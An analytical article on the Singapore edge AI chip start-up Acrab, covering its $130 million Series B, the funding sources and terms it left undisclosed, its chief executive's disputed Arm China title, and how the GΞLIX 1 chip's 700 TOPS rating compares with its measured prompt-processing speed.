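# Acrab's $130 million Series B and the edge AI chip it pays for

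## What Acrab announced, and what the company is

Acrab is a Singapore company that designs chips that run AI on a desk, in a car or in a robot instead of in a remote data centre. It started in 2024 and stayed out of public view until June 2026. So far it has shown one chip, GΞLIX 1, and a small computer built around it called Agent Box. Acrab (2026) announced a $130 million Series B on 6 August 2026. A Series B follows a start-up's seed and Series A funding rounds, and its investors usually buy new shares, so the money goes to the company.

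The press release names two investors, Vertex Ventures SEA & India and Vertex Growth, both of which had invested in Acrab before. Acrab intends to spend the money on scaling up its products, expanding its ecosystem (the device makers and developers it wants to build on its chip) and developing its next computing platform. It also mentioned "expected revenue within this year". DealStreetAsia's *AI startup Acrab raises $130m in Vertex-backed Series B funding* (2026) took this to mean that revenue would begin in 2026, which implies that Acrab had sold little or nothing by August. Acrab gave no amount, so even one small order by 31 December would meet the forecast.

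Acrab did not disclose its valuation, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the company the $130 million bought. It also did not say who led the round or how much each investor put in, and it described the other investors only as institutions from Europe and Southeast Asia. DealStreetAsia asked Acrab for the valuation and the new investors' names, and reported no reply. A one-line item in Axios (2026) credited the round to the two Vertex funds alone and called them insiders, meaning existing shareholders.

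The August release also includes no customer names, no price or delivery date for Agent Box, and no information about who manufactures the chip. When Acrab first announced its plans in June, Tech Edition's *Acrab secures over US$350 million in cumulative financing* noted that the company had disclosed no customers, deployment sites, manufacturing partners or production timelines. At the end of July, Sohail (2026), in *Singaporean Startup’s Gelix 1 AI Chip With 20-Core CPU, 273GB/s Bandwidth*, still listed price and availability as unknown.

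### What an edge AI company sells

Acrab calls its business "agentic AI compute infrastructure". The word "infrastructure" can mislead, because in most business news AI infrastructure means data centres, which are buildings full of servers that train AI models and then run them for customers over the internet. Running a trained model is called inference.

EUCLYD, a Dutch start-up founded in 2024, the same year as Acrab, designs chips for data-centre inference. According to IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026), it puts 32 of its chip packages into one rack that draws 125 kilowatts, and it estimates that the rack can produce 7.68 million tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit that language models read and write and that their suppliers usually bill by. Chipverse, an Egyptian company also founded in 2024, offers businesses access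 to graphics processors and servers that it hosts itself, as allAfrica reported. In this kind of business, many users share a machine in someone else's building and pay for what they use.

An edge AI company sells the machine or the chip inside it. The buyer pays for the hardware once and afterwards mainly for electricity. When Acrab (2026) launched its chip in July, it gave the usual reasons for running AI locally: no recurring token fees, sensitive data that stays with the user, a shorter wait for an answer, and a device that keeps its core functions when the connection is poor. The drawbacks are that one household or office bears the whole cost of a machine that may sit idle for much of the day, and that the machine can only be as powerful as a desk or a car allows. Under Acrab's plan, developers could still send a task to the cloud when the local device is not enough.

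Small edge AI computers are already on sale. In February, the hardware maker M5Stack launched a pyramid-shaped one that sells for $199 with 4 gigabytes of memory or $249 with 8 (Mendoza, 2026, *Axera AX8850 edge platform arrives in a pyramid-style design*). Its main component is a system-on-chip (SoC), a single chip that holds the processors and controllers a computer needs. This SoC has an eight-core CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software, and a neural processing unit (NPU), which is built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. The computer mostly processes images and video, such as by picking out objects in a camera feed.

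GΞLIX 1 is also an SoC with a CPU and an NPU, plus a graphics processor, but Acrab designed it for far larger models. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values set during training that a computer must hold in memory to run the model. Acrab is targeting models of up to about 100 billion parameters, which are far too large to fit in the pyramid. The models must also be open-weight, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware can download their parameters and run them. (Acrab says "open-source", which many people in the industry use loosely to mean the same thing.) The best-known commercial models are closed and run only on servers that their developers control or approve, so no edge chip can run them locally.

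A model with 100 billion parameters is large for a desktop machine but modest for a data centre. In August NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, described a model called Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters, although such a model uses only a fraction of them for each token. Acrab wrote in July that models in the 100-billion class had for years required cloud infrastructure, but NVIDIA had already presented the DGX Spark, a desktop machine for models of that size, at the CES trade show in January.

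The last term in Acrab's description, "agentic", refers to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools, files and devices. If someone tells an agent to find and total last year's invoices, the model's output determines each step, while ordinary software opens the folders, reads the files and adds up the figures. The model suits an NPU, and the ordinary software runs on the CPU.

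Acrab bases its pitch on this division of labour. Its chief executive, Ken Phua, argued in June that CPUs are becoming more important because agents depend on close coordination between the two kinds of processor. Vertex Holdings' *Acrab raises over US$350M to build the compute foundation for agentic AI* (2026) presents the same idea as the company's central bet. The reasoning is plausible, since an agent that spends half its time waiting for files gains little from a faster NPU. But Phua spent much of his career at Arm, which designs CPUs, and Vertex funds own part of Acrab. Neither June announcement includes a measurement of how much faster an agent runs with better coordination.

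Acrab wants to reach the market largely through other manufacturers. It listed network storage boxes, PCs, cars, and industrial and service robots as products that could carry its platform. In July it pitched Agent Box to end users as a one-time purchase that would relieve "token anxiety", but by November it was calling Agent Box a reference design, which is a working product that a chip maker builds to show other manufacturers how to use its chip. If the later description is accurate, Acrab's income will depend mostly on when other companies put GΞLIX 1 into their own products, which Acrab largely can't control.

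### The public record so far

Almost everything known about Acrab came out within about five months.

- 2024: Acrab's founding, by its own account. None of its four press releases from 2026 gives a month or names a founder. Phua appears in them only as chief executive.
- 17–18 June 2026: Acrab emerges from stealth, the period in which a start-up works without publicity, and puts its funding to date at over $350 million. TechNode Global dated the statement to a Wednesday, which was the 17th, while the copy on Vertex's website carries the date of the 18th. In it Acrab (2026) said that GΞLIX had proved itself in demanding real-world settings and was on its way to a first industry adoption and mass production.
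- 22–23 July: Acrab unveils GΞLIX 1 and Agent Box. Joseph Chen (2026), in *Singapore startup Acrab claims 7.5x speed edge over Mac Mini M4 Pro*, gave the date as the 22nd, and Acrab's release went out on the 23rd.
- 6 August: Acrab announces the Series B, two weeks after the launch and seven weeks after leaving stealth.
- 23 November: Acrab announces a memorandum of understanding with ModigenceVision, a Korean developer of 3D vision systems for robots. The two companies had signed it on 29 October at SWITCH, a technology fair in Singapore, according to the release as carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Acrab Signs MoU with ModigenceVision at SWITCH 2026* (2026).

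Nothing later had appeared by 5 December 2026, and Acrab had not yet announced any of the revenue it had forecast for that year.

The market Acrab emphasizes has changed during this time. An undated biography of Phua from the Singapore Semiconductor Industry Association (SSIA) gives the company's initial focus as the car cockpit, with robots and other edge devices to follow. In June Acrab listed personal computers and home hubs first among its markets and cars second. The July launch was for a desktop box, and the November agreement is about robots. This may only mean that one chip has several uses, which is what Acrab says it wants. But Acrab has not said which of these markets is closest to placing an order, so it is hard to tell what the August release means by "industrial deployments across domains".

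### Ken Phua and the Arm China title

Acrab has disclosed little about its customers or finances, so its announcements rely on its chief executive's record. Phua holds a doctorate in electronics engineering from the University of Manchester and has worked in the chip industry for more than twenty years. He spent much of that time at Arm, the British company that licenses processor designs to other chip makers and whose CPU cores GΞLIX 1 uses. *Ken Phua*, a profile by the Spanish foundation Fundación Bankinter, lists him as a former vice-president of global technology strategy at Arm. Acrab adds that he headed applications engineering in Asia and helped lead Arm's global intellectual property strategy. According to a DIGITIMES profile, he returned to Singapore after 25 years abroad.

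Acrab also said in its June release that he "later served as co-CEO of Arm China". The claim can be checked because the appointment was part of a very public fight.

Arm China is a joint venture, set up in April 2018, that licenses Arm's designs to Chinese companies. At the time of the dispute, Arm owned 49 per cent of it, and investors led by the Chinese private equity firm Hopu held the rest. Allen Wu, who had run Arm's Chinese operations since 2009, was its chairman and chief executive. On 10 June 2020, Arm and Hopu announced that the venture's board had voted to remove Wu after a whistle-blower complaint and an investigation into his conduct. The board had chosen two of the company's vice-presidents, Ken Phua and Phil Tang, to replace him, according to South China Morning Post's *UK chip firm Arm wrestles for control of Chinese joint venture*. They were to serve as interim co-CEOs while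 the board arranged a transition to new local leadership (Caixin Global, 2020).

Arm China, speaking for Wu's side, contradicted its shareholders the same day. CnTechPost's *What happened to ARM China?* (2020) reproduced its statement that Wu remained chairman and chief executive. According to Reuters (2020), Arm China argued a day later that the 4 June board meeting had not followed procedure and so could not change who ran the company. It added that it had already dismissed Tang on 26 May for "serious violations". The Reuters report contains no such accusation against Phua. Arm stood by its account.

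Arm and Hopu together represented the owners, which gave them the stronger formal position, but Wu held the company seal. In China this stamp authorises a company's official documents, and whoever holds it can keep acting in the company's name. TechNode reported that the seal let Wu effectively remain in control for nearly two years, and EqualOcean also reported that he stayed in charge after Arm announced new management.

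The dispute ended on 29 April 2022, and Phua had no part in the new arrangement. Arm, its parent company SoftBank, and Hopu announced that the board had unanimously appointed Renchen Liu and Eric Chen as co-CEOs (Arm, 2022). The Shenzhen authorities had also registered Liu as the venture's legal representative and general manager, so this time the board's choice had official recognition. Liu and Eric Chen later left, and Feng Chen, formerly of the chip manufacturer SMIC, succeeded them in February 2025 (Elaine Chen, 2025, *Arm China taps former SMIC exec as new CEO*).

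Phua's biography says he "served as co-CEO" of Arm China. Arm and Hopu did announce and defend his appointment, but the biography omits that it was interim and that the man he was supposed to replace never handed over the company. The wording suggests that Phua ran Arm China, while accounts of 2020 to 2022 suggest that he did not. The Fundación Bankinter profile is closer with "interim CEO/COO", and the SSIA biography does not mention Arm China.

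Vertex Holdings, TechNode Global and DIGITIMES all gave Phua's co-CEO title in 2026 without the qualification, although the international press had reported the story six years earlier. When several outlets repeat a statement about Acrab, that is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked it. The episode doesn't count against Phua as an engineer, and his years at Arm itself are not in dispute.

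## Where the $130 million came from and how the totals add up

In 2026, Acrab published funding figures of over $350 million in June, $130 million in August and more than $480 million in November. The November figure is the sum of the first two, although press coverage made this harder to see. Acrab has disclosed much less about who supplied the money and on what terms.

### How a Series B works

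In a Series B, the company and its investors agree on a pre-money valuation, which is what the company is worth before the new investment. They divide it by the number of existing shares to get the price of each new share. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the amount invested. The new shares' portion of the company is the amount invested divided by the post-money valuation.

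Existing shareholders keep all their shares, but each share becomes a smaller part of the company. This is called dilution. The table below uses three hypothetical valuations for Acrab and a hypothetical count of 87 million shares before the round.

| Post-money valuation (hypothetical) | Pre-money valuation | Price per share | New shares | Stake that $130 million buys | Stake of an earlier 10% holder who buys nothing |
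|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $480 million | $350 million | $4.02 | 32.3 million | 27% | 7.3% |
| $650 million | $520 million | $5.98 | 21.8 million | 20% | 8.0% |
| $1 billion | $870 million | $10.00 | 13.0 million | 13% | 8.7% |

The $480 million row is a rough floor for the post-money valuation. Investors had already put more than $350 million into Acrab. If all of that money bought shares, and the Series B price was at least as high as every earlier price, those shares would be worth more than $350 million at the new price, before counting the shares of founders and employees. Adding the $130 million raised would put the post-money valuation above $480 million and the stake sold in the Series B below 27 per cent. The stake could be larger if Acrab sold the new shares for less than it had charged before, which investors call a down round.

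Other companies' rounds do not narrow the range much. XCENA, which makes memory-focused chips for AI servers, raised a Series B of $135 million at a valuation of $570 million, according to Verdict's *XCENA secures $135m to expand memory-focused AI infrastructure*. If that is a post-money figure, investors bought about 24 per cent of the company. Olix, a London start-up that designs AI chips for data centres, raised $312 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion, according to Eastern Eye's *British AI chip startup lands £231m funding*. On the same assumption, its investors bought about 9 per cent. Applying those percentages to Acrab's $130 million gives a valuation between about $550 million and $1.4 billion.

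An existing shareholder can avoid dilution by taking part in the round. In Acrab's case, someone with 10 per cent of the company would have to buy 10 per cent of the new shares, for $13 million. Venture investors often have a contractual right to do this, known as a pro rata right.

They also usually buy preferred shares, while founders and employees hold ordinary ones. The most important difference is the liquidation preference, which decides who gets paid first if someone buys the company or it closes. In a common version, preferred shareholders can either take back what they invested or convert to ordinary shares and take their percentage of the proceeds. Suppose the Series B investors paid $130 million for 13 per cent of Acrab. If someone later bought the company for $600 million, 13 per cent would be only $78 million, so they would take the $130 million instead. They would gain from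 converting only if the price was above $1 billion.

These preferences add up from round to round. If all of Acrab's $480 million carried the same right, its investors would take all the proceeds of any sale for $480 million or less, and the founders and employees would get nothing for their ordinary shares.

Preferred shares often come with protection against a down round as well. A common formula lowers the price at which they convert into ordinary shares:

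new conversion price = old price × (existing shares + shares the new money would have bought at the old price) ÷ (existing shares + shares actually issued)

In the $1 billion case, Acrab would have 100 million shares after the round, priced at $10 each. If it later raised $100 million at $5 a share, it would issue 20 million shares instead of the 10 million it would have issued at $10. The conversion price would fall to $10 × 110 ÷ 120, or about $9.17. The Series B investors' 13 million preferred shares would then convert into about 14.2 million ordinary shares, diluting every shareholder without this protection.

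Investors may also negotiate board seats or a veto over decisions such as selling the company. Acrab has not disclosed which of these rights it granted. Even a published valuation would need careful reading, because a post-money valuation applies the newest share price to every share, including ordinary shares with weaker rights.

### Why the total is more than $480 million

In June Acrab announced that it had received over $350 million since its founding. Its July release repeated the figure and dated it to June, before the Series B announcement. In August Acrab described the $130 million as "new funding" that followed its emergence from stealth with more than $350 million. The August release gives no new total, but DealStreetAsia reported a total of more than $480 million. Vertex Ventures SEA & India republished an adapted version of that article on its website on 7 August and, as a shareholder,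 was in a position to know if the number was wrong. Acrab also used the $480 million figure in its November release about ModigenceVision.

Verdict, a business news site, wrote, "With this round, Acrab's total funding has surpassed $350m". This is literally true, since the total is at least $480 million. But it could mislead readers into thinking that the Series B carried Acrab past $350 million, which would mean the company had raised only about $220 million before the round. It had already raised at least $350 million.

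Acrab raised nearly three-quarters of its money before the Series B, but it has not published the number, dates or sizes of those earlier rounds. It also hasn't said whether all of that money bought shares. "Financing" can include loans, or notes that convert into shares later, although Acrab's mention of "financing rounds" with venture capital firms suggests that most of it was equity.

The pace was fast. Depending on when in 2024 it started, Acrab had existed for between about 17 and 30 months when it announced the $350 million. That works out at $12 million to $20 million raised per month, for a company that had not yet shown a product to the public. (This is the rate at which money came in. Acrab has not published its spending.)

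Raising this much before a Series B is unusual, even for a chip company, which has to pay for an expensive design long before it can sell anything. XCENA had raised about $50 million before its Series B, a seventh of Acrab's figure. But Acrab is not the only AI chip company to have raised a large early round recently. Olix, also founded in 2024, raised $220 million at a valuation of $1 billion in February 2026, six months before its Series B.

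Acrab's Series B was a little over a third of its earlier total funding. XCENA's was 2.7 times as large as all its earlier funding, and Olix's was 1.4 times as large as its February round. Start-ups usually raise more each time, as they grow and their plans get more expensive.

The public figures fit several explanations for this. Funding round letters have no legal definition, so Acrab may have raised several large sums under other names before it called one a Series B. It may also have already paid for most of the first chip's development and need less for the next stage. Less favourably, Acrab may have wanted more than $130 million and been unable to get it on acceptable terms.

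It is also unclear how much of the $130 million Acrab has received. In June the company wrote that it "has received" the earlier money, but in August it only announced a financing round of $130 million. Investors sometimes pay in instalments that depend on the company reaching targets such as a working chip or a first order. Vertex may have paid this way before, since Acrab reported in June that Vertex had increased its investment as the company reached technological milestones, but that could equally describe separate rounds timed around those milestones.

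### Vertex and its tie to Temasek

The two investors that Acrab named in August belong to the same network. Vertex Ventures SEA & India backs young companies in Southeast Asia and India, and Vertex Growth backs later-stage companies. The network also includes funds in China, Israel, the United States and Japan, and a healthcare arm.

Vertex Holdings, a Singapore investment company, is the anchor investor in these funds. An anchor investor commits a large sum to a fund early, which helps the fund's managers raise the rest from others. Temasek, an investment company owned by the Singapore government, backs Vertex Holdings, according to Acrab's June release.

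State money therefore probably reached Acrab indirectly. Temasek supports Vertex Holdings, which puts money into the funds, and the funds' managers choose the companies. Acrab did not describe Temasek as a direct shareholder in any of its announcements from June to August. The connection gives Acrab a well-financed backer that can probably afford to invest again, but it is not evidence that Temasek or the Singapore government examined the chip and approved of it.

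The two Vertex funds may well have decided separately to invest, but an outsider should treat their support as closer to one opinion than two, because the same person leads both. According to Vertex Holdings, its chief executive, Kee Lock Chua, is also managing partner of each fund.

Vertex Holdings says both funds were among Acrab's earliest backers. This is a little surprising for Vertex Growth, because growth funds normally wait until a company has a product on the market or at least some revenue. It probably invested early because designing a chip can cost too much for an early-stage fund to cover alone.

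Chua said in June that Vertex had "increased our commitment at every step". Vertex could have put more dollars into each round and still ended up with a smaller percentage of Acrab, if it bought less than its pro rata portion of the new shares. Neither company has published the size of Vertex's stake.

Acrab has named one other early backer, "K3", which the last paragraph of its July release lists beside the two Vertex funds without identifying it. This is probably K3 Ventures, a Singapore venture capital firm. The August release does not mention K3, so it is unknown whether K3 invested in the Series B.

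### What backing from existing investors can signal

A funding round usually has a lead investor, who negotiates the price and terms for all the investors and often contributes the most money. Acrab called the Vertex funds "existing leading investors", which describes their standing among its shareholders and doesn't establish that either led this round. Verdict wrote that the two funds and the institutions from Europe and Southeast Asia led the investor support, but "led" can't have its usual meaning there because those are all the participants Acrab mentioned.

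Axios described the Vertex funds as insiders, and investors disagree about whether insider support for a round is a good sign. Those who think it is argue that insiders know more about the company than outsiders do. A shareholder of Vertex's standing normally sees a company's accounts, cash balance and engineering test results, and may have talked to prospective customers. This access matters more than usual with Acrab, because its public performance figures come from its own testing. If the chip had failed in the laboratory, Vertex would probably have known and could have declined to invest again.

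The main worry is that a valuation only insiders have agreed to is weaker evidence of what a company is worth. A new lead investor has every reason to argue for a low valuation, since it owns nothing yet and wants as many shares as possible for its money. An existing shareholder would also get more new shares at a low price, but a high price makes the shares it already holds look more valuable, and fund managers have to report those values to their own investors.

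Insiders may also invest to protect the money they have already put in. A hypothetical start-up will close unless it raises $20 million, and has a 30 per cent chance of being worth $1 billion if it survives. It offers 3 per cent of the company for the $20 million. That stake would be worth $30 million if the company succeeds, so its expected value is only $9 million, and a newcomer should refuse. But the investment makes sense for an insider who would still hold another 20 per cent of the company, because it also saves that stake, which has an expected value of $60 million.

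No public evidence suggests that Acrab was in this position. It had announced over $350 million seven weeks earlier, although it has not disclosed how much of that remained. The example shows only that an existing investor's decision to invest again is less informative than a new investor's decision to invest.

If the European and Southeast Asian institutions were new to Acrab and supplied a large part of the $130 million, then outsiders examined the company and accepted its price, which removes most of the worry about an insider round. DealStreetAsia called them new investors. Acrab's release mentioned them separately from the "existing" Vertex funds, which implies that they were new but does not confirm it. The release also does not give the amount they contributed.

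Acrab described these institutions as "renowned" but did not name them. Some investors ask for confidentiality. But a well-known name would have helped Acrab with customers and future investors, so it is reasonable to give the unnamed ones little weight until Acrab or the investors identify them.

The funding announcement came two weeks after the chip's launch. Investors normally need longer than that to examine a company and agree on contracts, so Acrab's investors had probably settled most of the terms before the launch. If so, they relied on private demonstrations and Acrab's own data, and the public reception of Agent Box had little effect on the price.

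### The reported link to CATL

In June Acrab also mentioned "strategic industry investors" but did not name any. A strategic investor is a company that buys a stake partly for business reasons, such as expecting to become a customer or supplier. One report has since connected Acrab with CATL, a Chinese company that is the world's largest maker of electric vehicle batteries.

The technology site TechRadar published the report on 2 August, four days before the Series B announcement. The headline of *Startup backed by the world's largest battery maker* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents CATL's backing as a fact, but the article is more cautious. It relies on PC Watch, a Japanese computing news site, for the observation that copyright notices mention CATL, and it uses "if" when discussing the connection.

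A copyright notice is poor evidence of share ownership because it only identifies who claims the rights to a text, an image or a piece of software. CATL's name could appear in one because CATL owns part of Acrab, but also because the two companies developed something together, Acrab licensed material from CATL, or someone reused a template. If anything, a notice is better evidence of work on a product than of an investment. It can't show the size of any stake or when CATL bought it.

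CATL's other activities make an investment in Acrab plausible, but they do not show that it made one. Li's *CATL powers into chip market* reported in March 2025 that CATL was quietly expanding into semiconductors by investing in chip-design start-ups. In December 2025 a company owned by CATL agreed to set up an automotive chip business with a subsidiary of the chip developer Guoxin Micro and other partners, with registered capital of 300 million yuan ($43 million) (Yahoo Finance, *Chinese EV battery giant CATL and Guoxin Micro set up new automotive*, 2025). Acrab's early interest in car cockpits would fit this strategy, but it would also fit the plans of many other car suppliers.

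The Guoxin Micro venture is also much better documented. A filing to the Shenzhen Stock Exchange named the CATL company involved, its partners and the capital. No comparable document has come to light for Acrab. Acrab did not mention CATL in its June, July or August releases, and neither did Vertex Holdings in its own account of the investment. Verdict and Axios covered the Series B after the TechRadar article without mentioning CATL, but that is weak evidence because both mostly summarised what Acrab had announced.

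Coverage of CATL's own deals doesn't settle the question either. Caixin's *CATL Buys Into AI Data-Center Supply Chain* (2026) reported on 18 August that CATL had agreed to buy 49 per cent of Zhongheng, a data-centre power supplier, and would put 4.1 billion yuan ($608 million) into it. Caixin counted this as CATL's third major investment in AI infrastructure in five months, after the data-centre company VNET and the AI developer DeepSeek. Acrab is not among the three, but the count would leave out a small stake or one bought before the spring of 2026.

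Even if CATL owns part of Acrab, it probably did not supply the $130 million. Acrab described the other Series B investors as European and Southeast Asian institutions. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, would not fit that description unless it invested through a foreign subsidiary. Any CATL stake more likely dates from the earlier rounds, when CATL could have been one of the unnamed strategic investors.

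Acrab's shareholder register could settle the matter, although a stake held through an intermediary might not appear under CATL's name. In Singapore, anyone can buy a record of a private company's shareholders for a small fee. But Acrab's June release calls the company "Acrab Inc", while the names of private companies in Singapore normally end in "Pte Ltd". The company that took the investors' money may therefore be registered in another country, and some places where start-ups often register, such as the Cayman Islands, do not make shareholder registers public.

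## The GΞLIX 1 chip and how fast it reads a prompt

GΞLIX 1 is the main result so far of the $480 million Acrab has raised. Acrab has published a list of the chip's parts and the result of one speed test, in which GΞLIX 1 read a prompt 7.5 times as fast as a Mac Mini. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test on GΞLIX 1, but many people own the Mac, and some have published their own measurements.

### The parts of the chip

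GΞLIX 1 uses a 5-nanometre manufacturing process. The number once described the size of a feature on the chip, but now labels a generation of manufacturing technology. Each new generation fits more transistors into the same area and usually needs less energy per operation. Apple's M4 Pro, the chip in the Mac Mini that Acrab chose for its comparison, uses a newer 3-nanometre process. An older process is cheaper, which suits a start-up, but any advantage over Apple has to come from Acrab's design.

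The 20-core Arm CPU runs the operating system and an agent's ordinary software. While a model runs, it also splits text into tokens and assigns work to the other processors. Acrab has not disclosed which Arm cores it chose, which matters more than the number of cores because Arm designs both small cores that save power and large ones for fast laptops. Axera's AX8860P, a rival edge chip, has 16 of Arm's small Cortex-A55 cores, according to *Pocket-sized Linux AI box runs on 256-TOPS Axera chip* (Mendoza, 2026). Sohail noticed that NVIDIA's DGX Spark also has a 20-core Arm CPU and wondered whether GΞLIX 1 contains the same MediaTek processor, but the matching core count is the only published evidence for this so far.

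TechRadar gave the GPU's speed as 3 TFLOPS, or 3 trillion calculations a second on numbers with a fractional part. That is enough to draw an on-screen interface but very little for running a large model.

The NPU does the model's matrix arithmetic, multiplying large grids of numbers. It contains thousands of small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Acrab calls its NPU "multicore" but doesn't give the number of cores.

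One of Acrab's launch slides also advertises "3x Attention Acceleration Tech", but it gives no baseline for the 3x. Attention is the step in which a model determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one. It uses a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. Softmax needs exponentials, which circuits built for multiplying and adding handle badly. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Intel added support for functions of this kind to Crescent Island, its new AI chip for data centres, and that AMD and NVIDIA have also made them a priority.

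Caches are small, fast memories on the chip itself. GΞLIX 1 has 8 megabytes of level-1 (L1) cache, the kind closest to the processing circuits, and a shared level-2 (L2) cache that delivers 768 gigabytes a second, 2.8 times the main memory's 273. When processing a prompt, the chip copies a block of parameters into cache and applies it to many tokens before fetching the next block. With a smaller cache, the chip has to read from main memory more often. Acrab has not given the size of the L2 cache. Crescent Island, a 350-watt server card, has 16 megabytes of L1 and 32 of L2. Europa, an edge chip from the start-up Axelera, has 128 megabytes of L2, according to DQIndia's *Axelera announces Europa AIPU, sets industry benchmark for AI accelerator performance*.

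The remaining parts are several camera inputs, a cluster of video processors and a high-resolution display engine. These suit a car or a robot better than a desktop computer. A robot's cameras can connect directly to the chip, the video processors clean up and resize each frame, and a model on the NPU identifies what is in it. The display engine can drive a car's cockpit screens. SiMa's chips for this kind of work have a similar combination of parts. The *MLSoC Modalix Product Family Product Brief* (2025) lists several camera interfaces and a signal processor that serves as a "Computer Vision Unit".

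A desktop box can use the display engine if someone plugs in a monitor, and the video processors can prepare clips for a model that accepts video. The camera inputs would probably go unused in most homes and offices, but they still take up space on every chip. Their presence fits the SSIA's account that Acrab started with the car cockpit. They also make the chip a natural fit for the November agreement with ModigenceVision, whose MARU platform combines sensors with a computer. Both chief executives described the project as something they "will test", so it does not yet show that GΞLIX 1 works well in a robot.

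### What 700 TOPS means

TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, so the peak figure for an NPU is:

peak operations per second = 2 × number of multiply-and-add circuits × clock speed

An NPU with 175,000 of these circuits running at 1 gigahertz (a billion cycles a second) would have a peak of 350 TOPS. It would reach that speed only if every circuit had new numbers to work on every cycle.

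Acrab's release of 23 July gives no TOPS figure. The launch slides listed 700 TOPS, while Open Source For You's *Edge AI Chip Targets Local Large Models* reported "up to 650". In the November release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz, Acrab described the 700 TOPS as "effective NPU performance with sparsity".

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. In the most common scheme, at least two of every four neighbouring parameters must be zero. The chip then does half the multiplications, but its maker counts the skipped ones too, which doubles the TOPS figure. If Acrab used this scheme, GΞLIX 1's dense performance, meaning its speed without skipping, is about 350 TOPS.

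Most open-weight models do not have zeros in this pattern. Someone has to prune the model first by setting half of the affected parameters to zero, then usually retrain it to recover the lost accuracy. Skipping zeros can also interrupt the flow of work through a chip. An engineer at Imagination, which licenses GPU designs, called these interruptions "bubbles" in Wccftech's *Apple’s Former GPU Supplier Imagination Tech Shares AI GPU Advantages Over NVIDIA*. He was promoting his company's way of avoiding them, but the problem is well known. The dense figure is the relevant one for someone who downloads an ordinary model.

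Acrab has also not disclosed the number format. Halving the number of bits usually about doubles the operations a chip can do per second. If 700 TOPS is a 4-bit figure, the dense peak might be 350 TOPS at 4 bits, 175 at 8 bits and 88 at 16 bits. If it is an 8-bit figure, the dense peak at 8 bits would be 350. Figures for competing chips are often more specific. Axelera gives 629 TOPS at 8 bits for Europa, and Sipeed, a hardware maker that uses the AX8860P, gives 256 dense TOPS at 4 bits for that chip. Acrab's dense 4-bit figure could be as low as 350 TOPS, which is much closer to 256 than 700 is.

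### How a model reads a prompt

Before a model can answer, it has to process the whole prompt. This stage is called prefill, and it works like this:

1. Software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers.
2. The model passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer it multiplies every token's list by matrices of parameters to produce a query, a key and a value.
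3. In the attention step, the model compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and blends their values according to how well they match. The chip stores the keys and values in the KV cache, so that it does not have to compute them again later.
4. The rest of the layer transforms each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router picks a few groups of parameters, called experts, for each token and leaves the others unused.
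5. After the last layer, the model uses the result for the final token to choose the first token of its answer.

Prefill then ends and decode begins, in which the model writes one token at a time and memory speed usually sets the pace.

Arithmetic usually limits prefill speed because the whole prompt is available at the start, so the chip can fetch a block of parameters from memory once and apply it to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Acrab's test model, Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token, according to Jetson AI Lab's *Gemma 4 26B-A4B*. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 25 gigabytes, which GΞLIX 1 could read in 0.09 seconds. If the chip handles 2,048 tokens at a time, a 10,000-token prompt takes five passes through the model, or about half a second of reading from memory.

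The arithmetic takes longer. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or about 7.6 billion operations, so the whole prompt requires 76 trillion. A chip that performed 20 trillion useful operations a second would take 3.8 seconds.

Attention takes more work as the text gets longer, because the model has to compare each new token with more earlier ones. This extra work hardly matters with short prompts. The developer jalemieux found in *How Fast Is Gemma 4 26B on a MacBook Pro?* that a more efficient attention method sped up prefill by only 2 per cent on 512-token prompts. Acrab's attention hardware should therefore help mainly with long documents and long conversations. Agents produce a lot of both, since each file or web page that a tool returns adds text for the model to read.

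### Acrab's test and the missing operations

Acrab reported that GΞLIX 1 read 1,416.8 tokens a second and a Mac Mini with the M4 Pro chip read 188.9. Both machines ran Gemma 26B A4B with a 10,000-token input (roughly 7,500 English words) and a "40K KV cache". At those speeds, GΞLIX 1 would start to answer after about 7 seconds and the Mac after about 53.

The GΞLIX 1 figure implies far less arithmetic than 700 TOPS suggests. At 7.6 billion operations per token, 1,416.8 tokens a second comes to about 10.8 trillion useful operations a second, or 1.5 per cent of 700 trillion. (It is also more than three times the GPU's rating, so the NPU probably did most of the work.)

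The table includes the same calculation for two other machines. NVIDIA rates the DGX Spark at 1 petaflop (1,000 trillion operations a second) at 4-bit precision. Its Gemma result comes from a user's test with an 8,192-token prompt, posted in *Gemma 4 Day-1 Inference on NVIDIA DGX Spark* (2026), a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The Qwen results are Sipeed's own, as Mendoza reported them.

| Chip or machine | Headline rating (trillion operations/s) | Model | Active parameters | Prefill (tokens/s) | Useful operations (trillion/s) | Share of rating |
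|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GΞLIX 1 | 700, with sparsity | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 3.8 billion | 1,417 | 10.8 | 1.5% |
| DGX Spark | 1,000 | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 3.8 billion | 5,053 | 38 | 3.8% |
| DGX Spark | 1,000 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 5,600 | 34 | 3.4% |
| AX8860P | 256, dense | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 6,300 | 38 | 15% |
| AX8860P | 256, dense | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 1,400 | 76 | 30% |

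No chip comes close to its headline rating on real prompts, but GΞLIX 1 reaches the smallest share of its rating among the chips compared here. Some of the gap comes from how Acrab states the rating, which assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the share doubles to about 3 per cent. If 700 TOPS is also a 4-bit figure, the share would be about 6 per cent if the test used 8-bit arithmetic and about 12 per cent if it used 16-bit.

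A chip's speed also depends on the model it runs. A mixture-of-experts model sends neighbouring tokens to different experts, so the chip does many small matrix multiplications instead of a few large ones, which leaves many of its circuits idle. The AX8860P reached 30 per cent of its rating on a model that uses all its parameters for every token, but only 15 per cent on a mixture-of-experts model.

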